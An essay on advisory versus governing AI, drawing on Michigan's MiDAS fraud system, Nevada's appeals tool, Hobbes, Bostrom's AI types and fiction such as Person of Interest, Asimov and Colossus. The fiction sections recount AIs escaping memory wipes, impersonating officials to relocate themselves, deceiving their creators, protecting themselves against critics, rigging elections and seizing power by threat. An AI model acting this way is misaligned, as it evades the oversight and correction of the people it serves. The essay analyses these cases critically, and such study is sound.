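# Advisory AI and AI with Direct Governing Power: How Fiction and Policy Debate Draw the Line

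## What is the difference between advising and governing?

An advisory AI's output takes effect only if a person adopts it, whereas an AI with direct authority makes choices that bind or affect people with no further human decision. Arguments about AI in government often depend on this distinction, as does some popular fiction. In the television series *Person of Interest*, an AI called the Machine names people at risk and leaves the response to humans, while its rival, Samaritan, reshapes society by its own judgement. Two American unemployment offices differed in the same way on a smaller scale.

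Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS charge people with benefit fraud. The exact process is not public, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs it from attorneys and court documents. The system searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged suspects. It sent each suspect a questionnaire through a mailbox on the benefits website, which they might have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply. A letter charging fraud followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began to garnish wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most of these cases went from start to finish without human review.

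Most of the accusations were false. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early state review of some of the cases found the system wrong 93% of the time. The complete review, which is more reliable, covered 62,784 cases against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). About 3,000 of the accused later won a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024). Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, in a story carried by Government Technology, point to a fault in importing data as part of the cause. Because of it, the system often accused people without the information it needed.

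The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the state's employment agency is bringing in a Google-run tool to advise on appeals over unemployment benefits. The rollout was delayed because the tool was less accurate than the agency wanted. The tool uses the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend that the state approve, deny or modify the claim, and at least one human referee then reviews the recommendation. Officials told Gizmodo (*Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*) that the tool would cut the time a referee needs to write a determination from several hours to, in some cases, five minutes. Nevada's own account of the project, published by the association of US state chief information officers (NASCIO, 2025), calls its philosophy "Resolutely Human-Centered".

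### Counsel and command

A refusal from a system like Michigan's and a draft refusal from one like Nevada's could match word for word. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained of the same problem in human speech, where people confuse orders with advice because both can be phrased as "Do this." He distinguished them by the reason behind the words. Someone giving a command expects obedience simply because it is their will, while someone giving counsel argues from the good of the listener.

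Hobbes concluded from this that people can bind themselves to obey a command but cannot owe obedience to advice, because the harm of ignoring advice falls on the person who ignores it. He added that if someone covenants to follow another's counsel, the counsel becomes a command. This matters for software because a rule requiring Nevada's referees to accept every recommendation would turn the program's advice into commands without any change to its code.

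The part of the definition about benefit applies less well to these systems. The state, not MiDAS, gained from garnished pay cheques. In a benefits office, the referee receives the advice, but the claimant suffers if it is bad. Hobbes treats counsel as harmless to liberty because the listener bears the consequences of a wrong choice, and that reasoning does not cover a claimant whom nobody is advising. The test of obligation still distinguishes the two systems, because Michigan's letters bound people, while Nevada's recommendations bind nobody until a referee signs.

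### Formal and real authority

A referee might have no duty to obey the software and still follow it every time. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes such cases by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders hold formal rights over a board they barely control, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

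Their model shows how the two come apart. A boss can carry out one of several projects, or none. A subordinate investigates and, with probability *e*, learns what every project would yield. The boss investigates too, and learns the same with probability *E*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project *he* likes best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind pick could land on a project that does real damage. With *g(E)* as the cost of her own investigation, her expected payoff is

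EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The middle term measures the subordinate's real authority. Suppose the boss is informed one time in ten and the subordinate nine times in ten. Her own judgement then settles 10% of cases. His recommendation settles another 81%, even though she could overrule him in any of them. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

In this model, it is sensible for a badly informed superior to rubber-stamp, so telling her to take her job more seriously will not stop it. Anything that raises *E* would help. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and Nevada's agency has a backlog dating from the pandemic. But a referee who has just conducted the hearing knows the case first-hand, while a busy executive approving a division's project may not. How much real authority the tool gains depends on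 whether referees keep and use that knowledge. One critic quoted by Carson Now expects them to become less careful: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

Control can also shift before the AI recommends anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to AI in firms, points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. A referee can reject a draft she dislikes, but she is less likely to notice an option it left out.

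### Two questions in one

The usual contrast between a modest advisor and a machine that rules conflates two questions: who puts a choice into effect, and whether the system is an optimiser. An optimiser has an objective, a quantity or goal by which it ranks possible outcomes, and searches for the best one.

MiDAS shows why the questions need separate answers. No official had to approve its accusations, yet nothing on the public record suggests that it searched for the best outcome by any measure. It compared records and flagged people for the state, which hoped to reduce fraud and raise revenue.

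Hobbes touched on the second question when he compared a ruler's counsellors to a person's memory. A person learns from natural objects, which act on the senses "without passion or interest of their own", whereas counsellors often have their own ends, which make their advice suspect. His first condition for a good counsellor was therefore that the counsellor's ends must not conflict with those of the person advised.

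The two questions can also be separated within a single program. In a 2012 essay that *Superintelligence 16* quotes at length, Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example. The software considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Karnofsky's point was that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action that would maximise some parameter. The tool then displays the result with an explanation, while the agent carries out the action. If a programmer can separate these steps, the same calculation can be used in either a tool or an agent.

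The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AI into four types that recur throughout this debate. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, gives three of the definitions:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another.
- A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range.

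The fourth type, the tool, is a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. The same summary suggests that the types are based on two scales, goal-directedness and human oversight. Dividing each scale in half gives four categories.

| | A person must adopt the output | The output takes effect with no further human decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reports facts or applies fixed rules** | A calculator that informs. Bostrom's tool in ordinary use, and the simplest oracles | A tax system that applies fixed rules and issues the bill. A tool running unattended |
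| **The system searches for whatever scores best by its objective** | An advisor that optimises, such as a route planner. An oracle built as a goal-seeking agent | An optimiser that rules, such as Samaritan. Bostrom's sovereign, and his genie while it carries out an order |

Some of these placements are open to argument. Karnofsky called Google Maps a tool and denied that it maximises anything. It is in the lower row here because it ranks routes by a score, although it searches among routes, not for the words most likely to make a driver obey. An oracle appears twice because Bostrom allows for both a passive question-answerer and a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Even the passive kind can have effects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a question-answering language model that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. It is in the left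 column because people decide whether to act on that text. Whether anyone can build a system that stays in that column is a separate problem.

The genie is the hardest to classify as advising or governing. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes it as following human orders of limited scope, and notes that it could question its user before and during the task. If it also describes its plan and waits for consent, its role is advisory. If the order is as broad as "keep this city safe", it differs very little from a sovereign. By Bostrom's definition, even an AI that held down an office job on its own initiative would count as a sovereign.

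Nevada's tool clearly belongs in the left column. Its row is less certain, because the published descriptions don't show whether it ranks possible rulings by score or only drafts text that fits the evidence.

The boxes also separate two kinds of harm. In the upper right, a crude program with no goal can repeat one mistake across tens of thousands of cases, as happened in Michigan. In the lower left, an advisor with a misaligned objective, one that differs from what the people affected want, can steer a decision-maker who still holds all formal power. Fears of rule by machine usually concern the lower right, which combines both dangers.

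### From informing to acting alone

A series of steps separates advising from governing. Engineers have drawn up scales of such steps for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), gives a plain-language version that can be condensed to five steps.

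| Step | What the system does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Sets out the facts or the full range of options | Nothing |
| Recommending | Narrows the options or suggests one, and acts only on approval | Nothing |
| Acting unless stopped | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| Acting and reporting | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |
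| Acting alone | Acts, with no human intervention | The action has happened, perhaps without the person's knowledge |

The biggest change comes between the second step and the third. An official who is ill, busy or bored blocks a recommendation by ignoring it, but if she ignores a system that acts unless stopped, the action goes ahead. Her veto, the power to stop a proposed action before it takes effect, therefore depends on her paying attention during the time allowed. Under the FAA standard, automation should stay at the second step for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, going no further than suggesting a preferred option. Decision aids should also supply data for judgement instead of commands that the user must execute, which is close to Hobbes's distinction.

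In most MiDAS cases, no agency official had to approve the accusation or even see it. The system can look like a case of the third step because it allowed ten days for a reply and thirty for an appeal, but the accused had to meet those deadlines. Although a chance to contest a decision is valuable, it leaves the burden on the person who knows least about how the system reached that decision.

Newer scales describe AI agents, meaning software that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. At the middle level, the *user* is the consultant, so the agent leads and asks the human for preferences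 and expertise. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists a scale that uses "consultant" in the opposite sense, for an *AI* that contributes only when a human calls on it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. In their example, an imaginary agent has the same model, tools and research request at all five levels of autonomy, and only the way it involves the user changes. Michigan made a similar change to MiDAS, which used far older technology. In August 2015 the agency stopped running the system without human intervention, which put a person back between the software's output and the accusation. How much that protects a claimant depends on what the person does. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed has similar risks to one that needs none.

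## How does Person of Interest draw the line?

*Person of Interest*, created by Jonathan Nolan, ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. In the story, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wants a computer that can search everyone's emails, phone calls and camera footage for the next terrorist. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds one, which the characters call the Machine.

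The Machine detects ordinary murders as well as terrorism. The government has no interest in the murders, so Finch programs the Machine to sort its results into "relevant" and "irrelevant" cases and to delete the irrelevant ones every night. He changes his mind after his business partner, Nathan Ingram, dies in a bombing and he finds Ingram on the irrelevant list. Finch starts receiving that list through a back door that Ingram had secretly built, and he hires John Reese, a burnt-out former CIA officer, to act on it. In a typical early episode, a name comes up and the two men try to prevent a killing. Later allies include Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin, and Root, a hacker who reveres the Machine.

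### What the Machine gives out

Finch gets only a Social Security number, the nine-digit identifier on an American's tax and benefit records. It reaches him through a payphone call, as a coded list of library books. The number may belong to the victim or the killer, so somebody has to follow the person to find out which. The government receives its numbers in a similar form. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan-written entry, the Machine inserts them into FBI and NSA reports with no sign of where they came from, and some of the people who act on them know the source only as "Research".

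The system is also closed. Officials cannot ask it about a person of their choosing, and nobody can alter it without physical access to the hardware, except in the aftermath of a cyberattack. Every midnight it erases its memory, then rebuilds itself in 1.618 seconds with only its core code and the relevant numbers.

Nolan explained the design in a 2013 Smithsonian magazine interview, *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. He and his writers had asked how anyone could build such a system conscientiously, and how to stop a government from using it to remove political rivals or sort citizens by their leanings. The simplest solution seemed to be a "black box" that takes in all the information and gives out only the right answers. He compared it to Gmail, whose users let software read their messages on the promise that no human will. Much of the mechanism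 came from Total Information Awareness, a real Pentagon programme of the early 2000s. He also admitted that a bare number is a good way to start a story.

Nolan explains the black box as a way to protect citizens from officials, and doesn't mention any danger from the computer itself. That danger enters the plot with the midnight wipe of the Machine's memories. Finch defends the wipe to Ingram by arguing that letting the Machine evolve beyond its code would be an "existential risk". Ingram thinks the wipe is cruel, because memories make people who they are.

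In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, people who receive only a number should have to become informed, because there is no proposal to rubber-stamp. Finch and Reese do investigate, through patient surveillance. Given the same number, the government often just kills the person, as Reese reminds Finch later in the series. Reese and Shaw both used to do that work. Withholding a recommendation leaves room for judgement, but the people who receive the number can still act out of habit.

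### An AI that takes orders

Samaritan is a rival to the Machine. Arthur Claypool, a university classmate of Finch's, had nearly finished it at the National Security Agency when officials confirmed that the Machine would work and shut his project down. Years later, Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm, obtains its code. John Greer, a former British spy who directs the firm's operations, offers the finished system to Ross Garrison, a US senator.

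Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* records his sales pitch that the Machine "spoke but never listened", whereas Samaritan listens and obeys. Samaritan is an open system, so an official can name a target and ask where that person is. Garrison later makes a similar offer to Control, who ran the government's side of the Machine programme, promising her an open system with plausible deniability, according to an episode summary on the same wiki.

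Samaritan starts out more subordinate than the Machine. The Machine decides for itself whose number to send, and no official can redirect it, so Greer's Samaritan looks like the safer purchase to a senator worried about control.

### The team refuses a killing

The 2014 episode "Death Benefit" strains Finch's arrangement. A leak has exposed the government's programme, and his team is handling terrorist cases as well as ordinary ones. The latest number belongs to Roger McCourt, a congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee and has spoken against surveillance. Finch and Reese assume somebody wants him dead. Reese poses as a Secret Service agent to guard him and is soon exchanging fire with Decima's gunmen.

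But the gunmen have orders to protect McCourt. Decima has been feeding him stock tips, and in return he is speeding up legislation that would open the government's surveillance feeds to Samaritan. In the Person of Interest Wiki's synopsis, Reese realizes that he and his friends are the threat Decima is protecting the congressman from. The Machine seems to have sent them McCourt's number so that they would kill him.

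The Machine's output contains no instruction to kill. It is a number like all the others the team has taken to mean a person to save or stop, and the three of them guess what the Machine intends. When Reese asks Finch whether the Machine would really want them to kill someone, Finch concedes that it might, if one death would save many lives.

Reese, Shaw and Finch argue about whether to kill Congressman McCourt while the police close in. Reese sees it as one life against many and points out that people died when they failed to act before, including their friend Joss Carter, a police detective. Shaw has come to enjoy saving people, and she reasons that they have only managed it by trusting the Machine, so they should trust it now. Finch tells them that if the Machine is asking for murder, "that's a place I can't go". He has already tried to talk McCourt out of the deal and then to buy him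 off, but McCourt believes Decima will serve the country better than an untrustworthy government. Reese walks into McCourt's room with his gun drawn, but the police find the congressman alive a few minutes later.

McCourt keeps his bargain, and Garrison agrees to let Greer run Samaritan on New York's surveillance feeds for 24 hours. Greer describes the trial as "just information", but he first tells Samaritan to find Harold Finch.

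The human veto works just as a defender of advisory AI would want, but the result looks disastrous. In the season finale, Root explains that once the team spared McCourt, its task changed from stopping Samaritan to surviving it. Yet killing him might not have stopped Samaritan. Greer wins permanent access by staging a bombing and blaming it on an anti-surveillance group, a plan that might have succeeded even with McCourt dead. The case for murder rested on a forecast that Finch could not check.

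### From answering to commanding

Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan* describes the 24-hour trial, in which the system finds several dozen terrorists within four hours. A Decima technician suggests switching on its full intelligence and letting it do more than observe, but the firm lacks the hardware. For that day, Samaritan can only watch and report. This is as purely advisory as it will ever be, but it is already dangerous because Greer chooses the questions. Nolan designed the black box to prevent anyone from having that control.

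By the finale, Decima has its hardware and Garrison has granted access to the feeds. When Samaritan comes online and requests instructions, Greer replies, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?", as quoted in *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* on the science fiction site io9. Greer had told Finch earlier that he never intended to control the system. He thinks the world needs structure, and that an AI would provide it through logic, free of human weaknesses.

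By Hobbes's test, Greer's question is the promise that turns counsel into command.

In the fourth-season episode "Prophets", Samaritan uses its position to rig an election by tampering with the data. A pollster, Simon Lee, predicts that the governor of New York will win re-election by 52 to 48, but the governor loses by that margin. The governor and his staff accept defeat, while Lee is rightly convinced that someone rigged the vote. One of Samaritan's operatives then kills the winner, Michelle Perez, at a public ceremony. Her running mate takes office, and Greer visits him. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5*, another fan-written page, adds that Samaritan did the same thing 57 more times around the country.

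Samaritan holds no office. New York still has a governor with full formal authority, but voters do not know that Samaritan is ruling them, so they cannot vote it out.

Finch's side hardly treats the electorate any better. Before Perez dies, Finch and Root discover that she once worked as an escort and try to blackmail her into resigning. Then, to save Lee from Samaritan's assassin, Finch visits him under a false name and persuades him that his forecast was wrong. The lie saves Lee's life because Samaritan stops treating him as a threat, but it also silences the only person who was disputing a stolen election.

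### The two systems argue

Five episodes later, in "The Cold War", Samaritan tries to draw the Machine out of hiding by showing what Samaritan can do for a city. For a day, the trains run at their best and crime vanishes from New York, partly because Samaritan's agents execute guilty people without trial. One operative persuades a battered wife not to kill her husband, then poisons him. When the Machine still refuses to talk, Samaritan fills the city with crime and traffic jams, and the Machine agrees to meet.

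The Machine and Samaritan meet at a school outside the city, where Root speaks for the Machine and a young boy speaks for Samaritan. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* records part of the exchange. The Machine says that it has a moral code, that Samaritan was built without one, and that it has learned how little gods differ from monsters. Samaritan answers that humans will destroy themselves without structure. The Machine defends free will while Samaritan insists on firm guidance, and Samaritan still intends to destroy the Machine when the talk ends.

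Flashbacks to 1973 explain why Greer agrees with Samaritan. As a young intelligence officer, he discovered that his superior was working for the KGB, and he concluded that loyalty was for sale and that "King and country" was an illusion. A ruler whom nobody can bribe would obviously appeal to such a man. The day without crime gives his view some force, since fewer New Yorkers harmed one another. But Samaritan also causes the chaos that follows. It can restart crime in the city as well as stop it, and nobody in New York has a say in either decision.

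In the lines preserved on the wiki, the Machine bases its case on morality. By this stage in the series, it does more than hand out numbers and leave the rest to people, so it could not truthfully argue that its role is that limited.

### Does the Machine only advise?

The midnight wipe of the Machine's memories is the first restriction to fail. The Machine invents a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, and through him runs a company whose employees type its encrypted memories back in. Later it impersonates a senior official to confirm an order for its own relocation, and over five weeks it moves itself from a government site into the national power grid. Workers at another company it created install the necessary boxes. The Machine forbids them to look inside, and one worker who does so disappears.

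In the episode "4C", the limit on what the Machine can tell the government causes a mistake. The agency that handles terrorist cases receives the number of a man whose testimony would embarrass the government, and assumes the embarrassment is the threat. The Machine sent the number because it foresaw that an assassin would crash a passenger plane to kill him. It can't explain this in nine digits, so it arranges for Reese to be aboard.

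Control eventually orders the Machine's deactivation. The Machine stops supplying the government but continues its work by sending the terrorist cases to Root and her friends. By the last season it is speaking to Finch in Root's voice and running a second team in Washington. In gunfights it guides Reese from moment to moment, which the characters call "God Mode". Finch rebuilds it for a time as an open system that his team can question freely. While it recovers from damage, it mistakes the team for a threat and sends an assassin after Reese.

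Samaritan, meanwhile, keeps supplying information. In one fourth-season plot, it alerts the government to smuggled vials of a deadly virus so that officials will retrieve and destroy them, then diverts the vials for its own use. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan and his fellow showrunner Greg Plageman discuss how Control's operatives act on Samaritan's reports. Nolan describes the fourth season as a private war between two AIs, both "manipulating" small teams of loyal humans. Plageman says that the Machine, like Samaritan, might be able to crash a stock market or end crime for a day, but that Finch had not coded it to do so and it might decide against it.

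| Conduct | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information that people act on | Puts numbers into FBI and NSA reports | Finds suspects in the 24-hour trial, and reports the smuggled virus |
| Directs its own people | Guides Root, Reese and a team in Washington | Commands Greer and thousands of operatives |
| Deceives officials | Impersonates one to confirm its own relocation | Forges a memo in Control's name |
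| Acts without a human decision | Puts Reese on the threatened plane | Rigs an election and attacks the stock exchange |

Each system does something in every row. Their scale and purposes are very different, but the series never has one AI simply advising while the other governs. By the time Greer hands command to Samaritan at the end of the third season, the Machine has relocated itself and begun directing people of its own.

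### Authority, values or upbringing

The difference in purpose is easier to defend. Samaritan is officially mandated to eliminate threats to national security, and then threats to its own survival. These mandates sound much like the Machine's, but Samaritan interprets them very freely. According to io9's review of the finale, what Samaritan counted as deviance when it first surveyed the population included looking at pornography, downloading pirated films and making anti-government remarks. io9's later piece *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* says that the Machine gives out people's information to save them, while Samaritan wants control and order and goes after problems before any threat exists.

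Near the end, Samaritan tells Finch that it does not want to exterminate or enslave humanity. It wants to reshape the environment so that people can operate as efficiently as possible, and it eliminates those who obstruct this. Preventing killings leaves most of life alone, but Samaritan's objective has no natural stopping point because almost anything a person does could be more efficient.

In "Prophets", Root offers another explanation, telling Finch that he is the difference between the two systems. The episode's flashbacks partly support her. In 2001, an early version of the Machine adds code to itself and claims that Finch wrote it. Another breaks into Ingram's computer and ignores Finch's attempts to reprogram it, and a third starts a fire and tries to suffocate Finch. He resolves to teach the Machine how to care. Samaritan had no such teacher, and io9's reviewer guesses that it built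 its moral code from what the government and Decima fed it. Finch accuses Greer of corrupting Samaritan, which Greer denies.

"Upbringing" may be too gentle a word, though, because both programmers selected among many versions of their AI. Finch built 43 versions of the Machine and kept the only one that learned to care. The others tried to escape, to kill him or to kill one another. Claypool put Samaritan through some 360,000 iterations, forcing it to delete parts of its code until a version managed to repair itself. He said it would "live, or die trying". Finch was selecting for concern for people and Claypool for survival, so Samaritan may have been ruthless before it dealt with Greer. A programmer who copied Finch's method would also face odds of 42 to 1 against success, and some of the failed versions would lie to him.

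Authority still matters in how each system treats a person who refuses it. When the team spares McCourt, the Machine sends nobody else to finish the job, although it could have asked Root, a former contract killer. In the penultimate episode, Finch has to decide whether to release a computer virus that will destroy both systems. He learns that the Machine could have released it without him but left the choice to him. By contrast, when Control begins to doubt Samaritan and confronts Greer, he tells her that she has failed a test, and his men take her away. Others die in the same purge.

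Finch's team therefore has a veto, but his restrictions on the Machine gave way long before, so the veto lasts only while the Machine chooses to honour it. It makes an exception in the final episode, when someone has to die on a rooftop to destroy the last copy of Samaritan. Finch locks Reese in a vault, intending to die himself, but the Machine sends Finch to the wrong building, and Reese dies on the right one. By then, whether the Machine advises or rules depends on its character, and even with a good character it has overruled Finch on a decision as personal as sacrificing his own life.

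### What critics object to

Scholars have written less about the differences between the two systems than about the total surveillance both depend on. Grondin and Hogue (2023), in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, argue that the series adds to the hype around big data as a cure-all and makes surveillance seem banal. In their view, the series could have supported a full analysis of the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but it portrays AI too uncritically as a detector of security risks.

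The plot supports Grondin and Hogue on accuracy. The Machine usually goes wrong because of a virus or battle damage, and very few stories are about a working Machine flagging someone who was never in any trouble. By contrast, most of the accusations from Michigan's MiDAS system were false. Because the Machine is so reliable, Finch and Reese have to find out what a number means but seldom have to decide whether to believe it. Grondin and Hogue are right that this skips the harder half of the problem.

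Nolan rejects the charge that the series is an apologia for the surveillance state. In the Smithsonian interview, he calls it a way to ask questions, not answer them. He also says that the premise takes mass surveillance as a given and that nobody is going to reverse it. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016), in *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, find this sense of inevitability troubling. They read the first four seasons through the sociologist Frank Furedi's work on fear. They see timid hints of a critique of American democracy, but in a story that leaves ordinary people with little power to act and discourages resistance.

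Their complaint also applies to the people who hold the veto. *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* (Grondin, 2014) quotes the opening narration, which begins "You are being watched". In most episodes, the public has no other role. A billionaire, a hacker and two former government killers decide what to do about the numbers. Nobody chose this group, and the people on the list do not know that it exists. Humans do decide how to act on the Machine's output, but they are a small secret group, so this arrangement answers Nolan's worry about corrupt officials only as long as the group stays honest.

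*Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a short critical essay from MediaCommons, examines the show's final season. Before seeing the ending, its writer had found the show's treatment of surveillance "anything but sanguine". The season opens with glitches in the title sequence and the heroes reclassified as threats. The essay argues that the episodes then calm this alarm and restore trust in automated security, first by making the Machine feminine and then by making its routines sentimental. The Machine spends the last two episodes in the form of Root, recalling its moral education and teaching its agents about sacrifice. The essay also describes both systems as seeking to govern humanity by different means, a description that fits the later plot better than the contrast between an advisor and a ruler.

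Nolan has explained the use of Root's form as the end of the Machine's journey from a notion to a person, which is compatible with the criticism. The rooftop deception seems like an act of love because the Machine has a dead friend's face and voice. If Samaritan had misled Finch in the same way, through the boy or a line of text, few viewers would have seen it as kindness.

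## How do other stories put a machine in charge?

Samaritan needs a bribed congressman and a staged bombing to get its power. In most other well-known stories about machine rule, people give the power away. In some, they follow a machine's good advice until they can no longer do without it. In others, they deliberately hand over command because they do not trust one another with it. In still others, they never learn what is really ruling them. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people knowingly and happily live under machine rule.

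### Advisors that nobody can disobey

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place in 2052. Four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, work out what the world should produce and where. They have no police or legal powers, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, points out that a Machine cannot enforce its answers. People follow the answers because they work, and unemployment, famine and war have disappeared. Madame Szegeczowska, who administers Europe, asks what her Machine can tell her except "Do this and it will be best for you", which is counsel by Hobbes's definition.

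The officials who receive this advice keep their formal authority but have stopped deciding much, and the Machines hold nearly all the real authority. Ching Hso-lin, in Shanghai, admits that his job is largely a sinecure. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropics, explains that his people do what the Machine says, then immediately calls it a labour-saving device they could manage without.

Then small things go wrong. The world makes too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a food plant in China lays off workers. Byerley asks for a check on the Machines, but the research director replies that no human could do one, because engineers used each generation of electronic brain to design the next, ten times over. Byerley asks a Machine about the problem, and it answers that the matter "admits of no explanation".

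He notices that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. He concludes that they are ignoring the computer's advice in order to discredit it, and plans to ban the Society and bar its members from responsible jobs. Before acting, he consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology.

Calvin tells Byerley that disobedience makes no difference. When an executive departs from a Machine's directions, the Machine learns how far and in which direction he strays, and allows for it in the next problem. Suppose it wants a steel director to produce 100 tons and has found that he always exceeds its figure by a tenth. It tells him to make 91, and he makes 100, believing he has defied it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who knows enough can take a decision back from a subordinate. The steel director can't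 regain control by overruling the Machine, because it has already allowed for his doing so.

According to Calvin, the Machines are making the errors on purpose. The First Law forbids Asimov's robots to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Calvin argues that the Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole because they work for everybody. In her view, losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else, so they protect themselves first, by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. EBSCO's reference entry on the story describes the Machines as making conflict avoidable while making themselves indispensable.

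Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of the canal when a cave-in occurred. Officials then fed his original data back into the Machine and got a different answer from the one he had used. He protested that the Machine had changed its answer and that he had followed the first one faithfully. Ngoma laughs at this because he thinks a man in that position would hardly blame himself. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth and lost his post because he obeyed the Machine.

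Asimov's Machines have no formal power and only make recommendations, yet they choose who runs industry and where civilisation is heading. This removes the usual reassurance that people can ignore an advisor. Calvin thinks the Machines might be leading humanity towards a farming society or a caste system without telling people.

The argument needs strong assumptions. A Machine can correct for disobedience only if it can predict it, so a director who tossed a coin before each decision would be harder to manage. The Machines also have a near monopoly on economic advice. Calvin admits that she is guessing, and the Machines will not confirm her guess. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, is more hopeful about what people still contribute. His example is cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and even touching it with their tongues. Nobody knows exactly what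 they are testing for, so nobody can give the Machine the data to replace them. But the buyers supply only an input and have no control over what the Machine does with it.

Byerley finds Calvin's theory horrible, but she thinks it may be wonderful. She says that humanity never had a say in its future, because the weather, the economy and war always determined it. Her comparison leaves out that the Machines, unlike the weather, single out their critics and take away their jobs.

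The 2004 film *I, Robot* gave the Machines' role to a computer called VIKI, which sends robots into the streets to impose its rule by force. A takeover by force is easier to film, but it leaves out the most original part of Asimov's idea.

### Machines that people trust with the missiles

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer sole control of the country's nuclear weapons. The President expects a machine without emotions to make the world safer. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor so that no enemy can switch it off, which means he can't either.

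In the film, Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree. The two computers start with multiplication tables and quickly reach mathematics that nobody can follow. When the leaders cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link too late to save a Siberian oil field and a nearby town.

From then on, Colossus expands its power by threat. The government gave it control of only the missiles, but with them it can demand everything else. It orders the killing of Guardian's creator and executes programmers who try to overload it. Technicians in both countries secretly start replacing the weapons' triggers with fakes. Colossus lets them carry on for a while, then detonates two missiles, killing thousands. It offers humanity a choice between peace with plenty and the peace of "unburied dead".

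The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the machine as developing ambitions of its own. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Colossus* stresses instead that the machine has a single purpose and turns on its makers without any sabotage. The plot mostly supports the second reading. Colossus announces that it has prevented war, as its designers intended, and nobody had ruled out taking over the world as a way to do that. Its promise to raise humankind to new heights is harder to explain this way, because it goes beyond missile defence.

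The film also gives viewers little reason to think Colossus would govern well. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the evidence amounts to a few lines about a new statement on gravitation and the confirmation of a theory about the expanding universe. Skill at physics doesn't qualify Colossus to move half a million people off Crete, where it wants a bigger computer built.

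In the film, when Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, Forbin answers "Never!" The novel ends with a less certain "Never?" In Jones's sequels, people overthrow Colossus with help from Martians, who turn out to want half of the Earth's oxygen.

*WarGames* (1983) begins with two officers in an underground launch centre who receive what looks like a genuine order to fire. One refuses to turn his key. The order was a test, and 22% of the crews failed to launch, according to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007). John McKittrick, an engineer at the air defence command NORAD, treats their reluctance as a fault in the system. He advises his superiors to "Get the men out of the loop", as quoted by IT Brew. General Beringer opposes the change, according to IMDb's plot summary, but McKittrick gets his way, and the crews are replaced by WOPR, a supercomputer that simulates nuclear wars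 day and night.

In *WarGames*, David Lightman, a teenage hacker, accidentally dials into the military computer WOPR and starts what he thinks is a computer game. WOPR keeps playing after he disconnects and fills NORAD's screens with simulated Soviet bombers, submarines and missiles. The officers watching nearly retaliate. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, argues that the film plays with the distinction between game and reality and raises the question of whether that distinction matters at all.

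At this point, WOPR is only informing people, and they almost destroy the world because of what it tells them. Then its designer, Stephen Falken, persuades Beringer to wait and see whether the first warheads land, and none do. Everyone is saved because Beringer hesitates, which is the human quality McKittrick removed from the launch centres.

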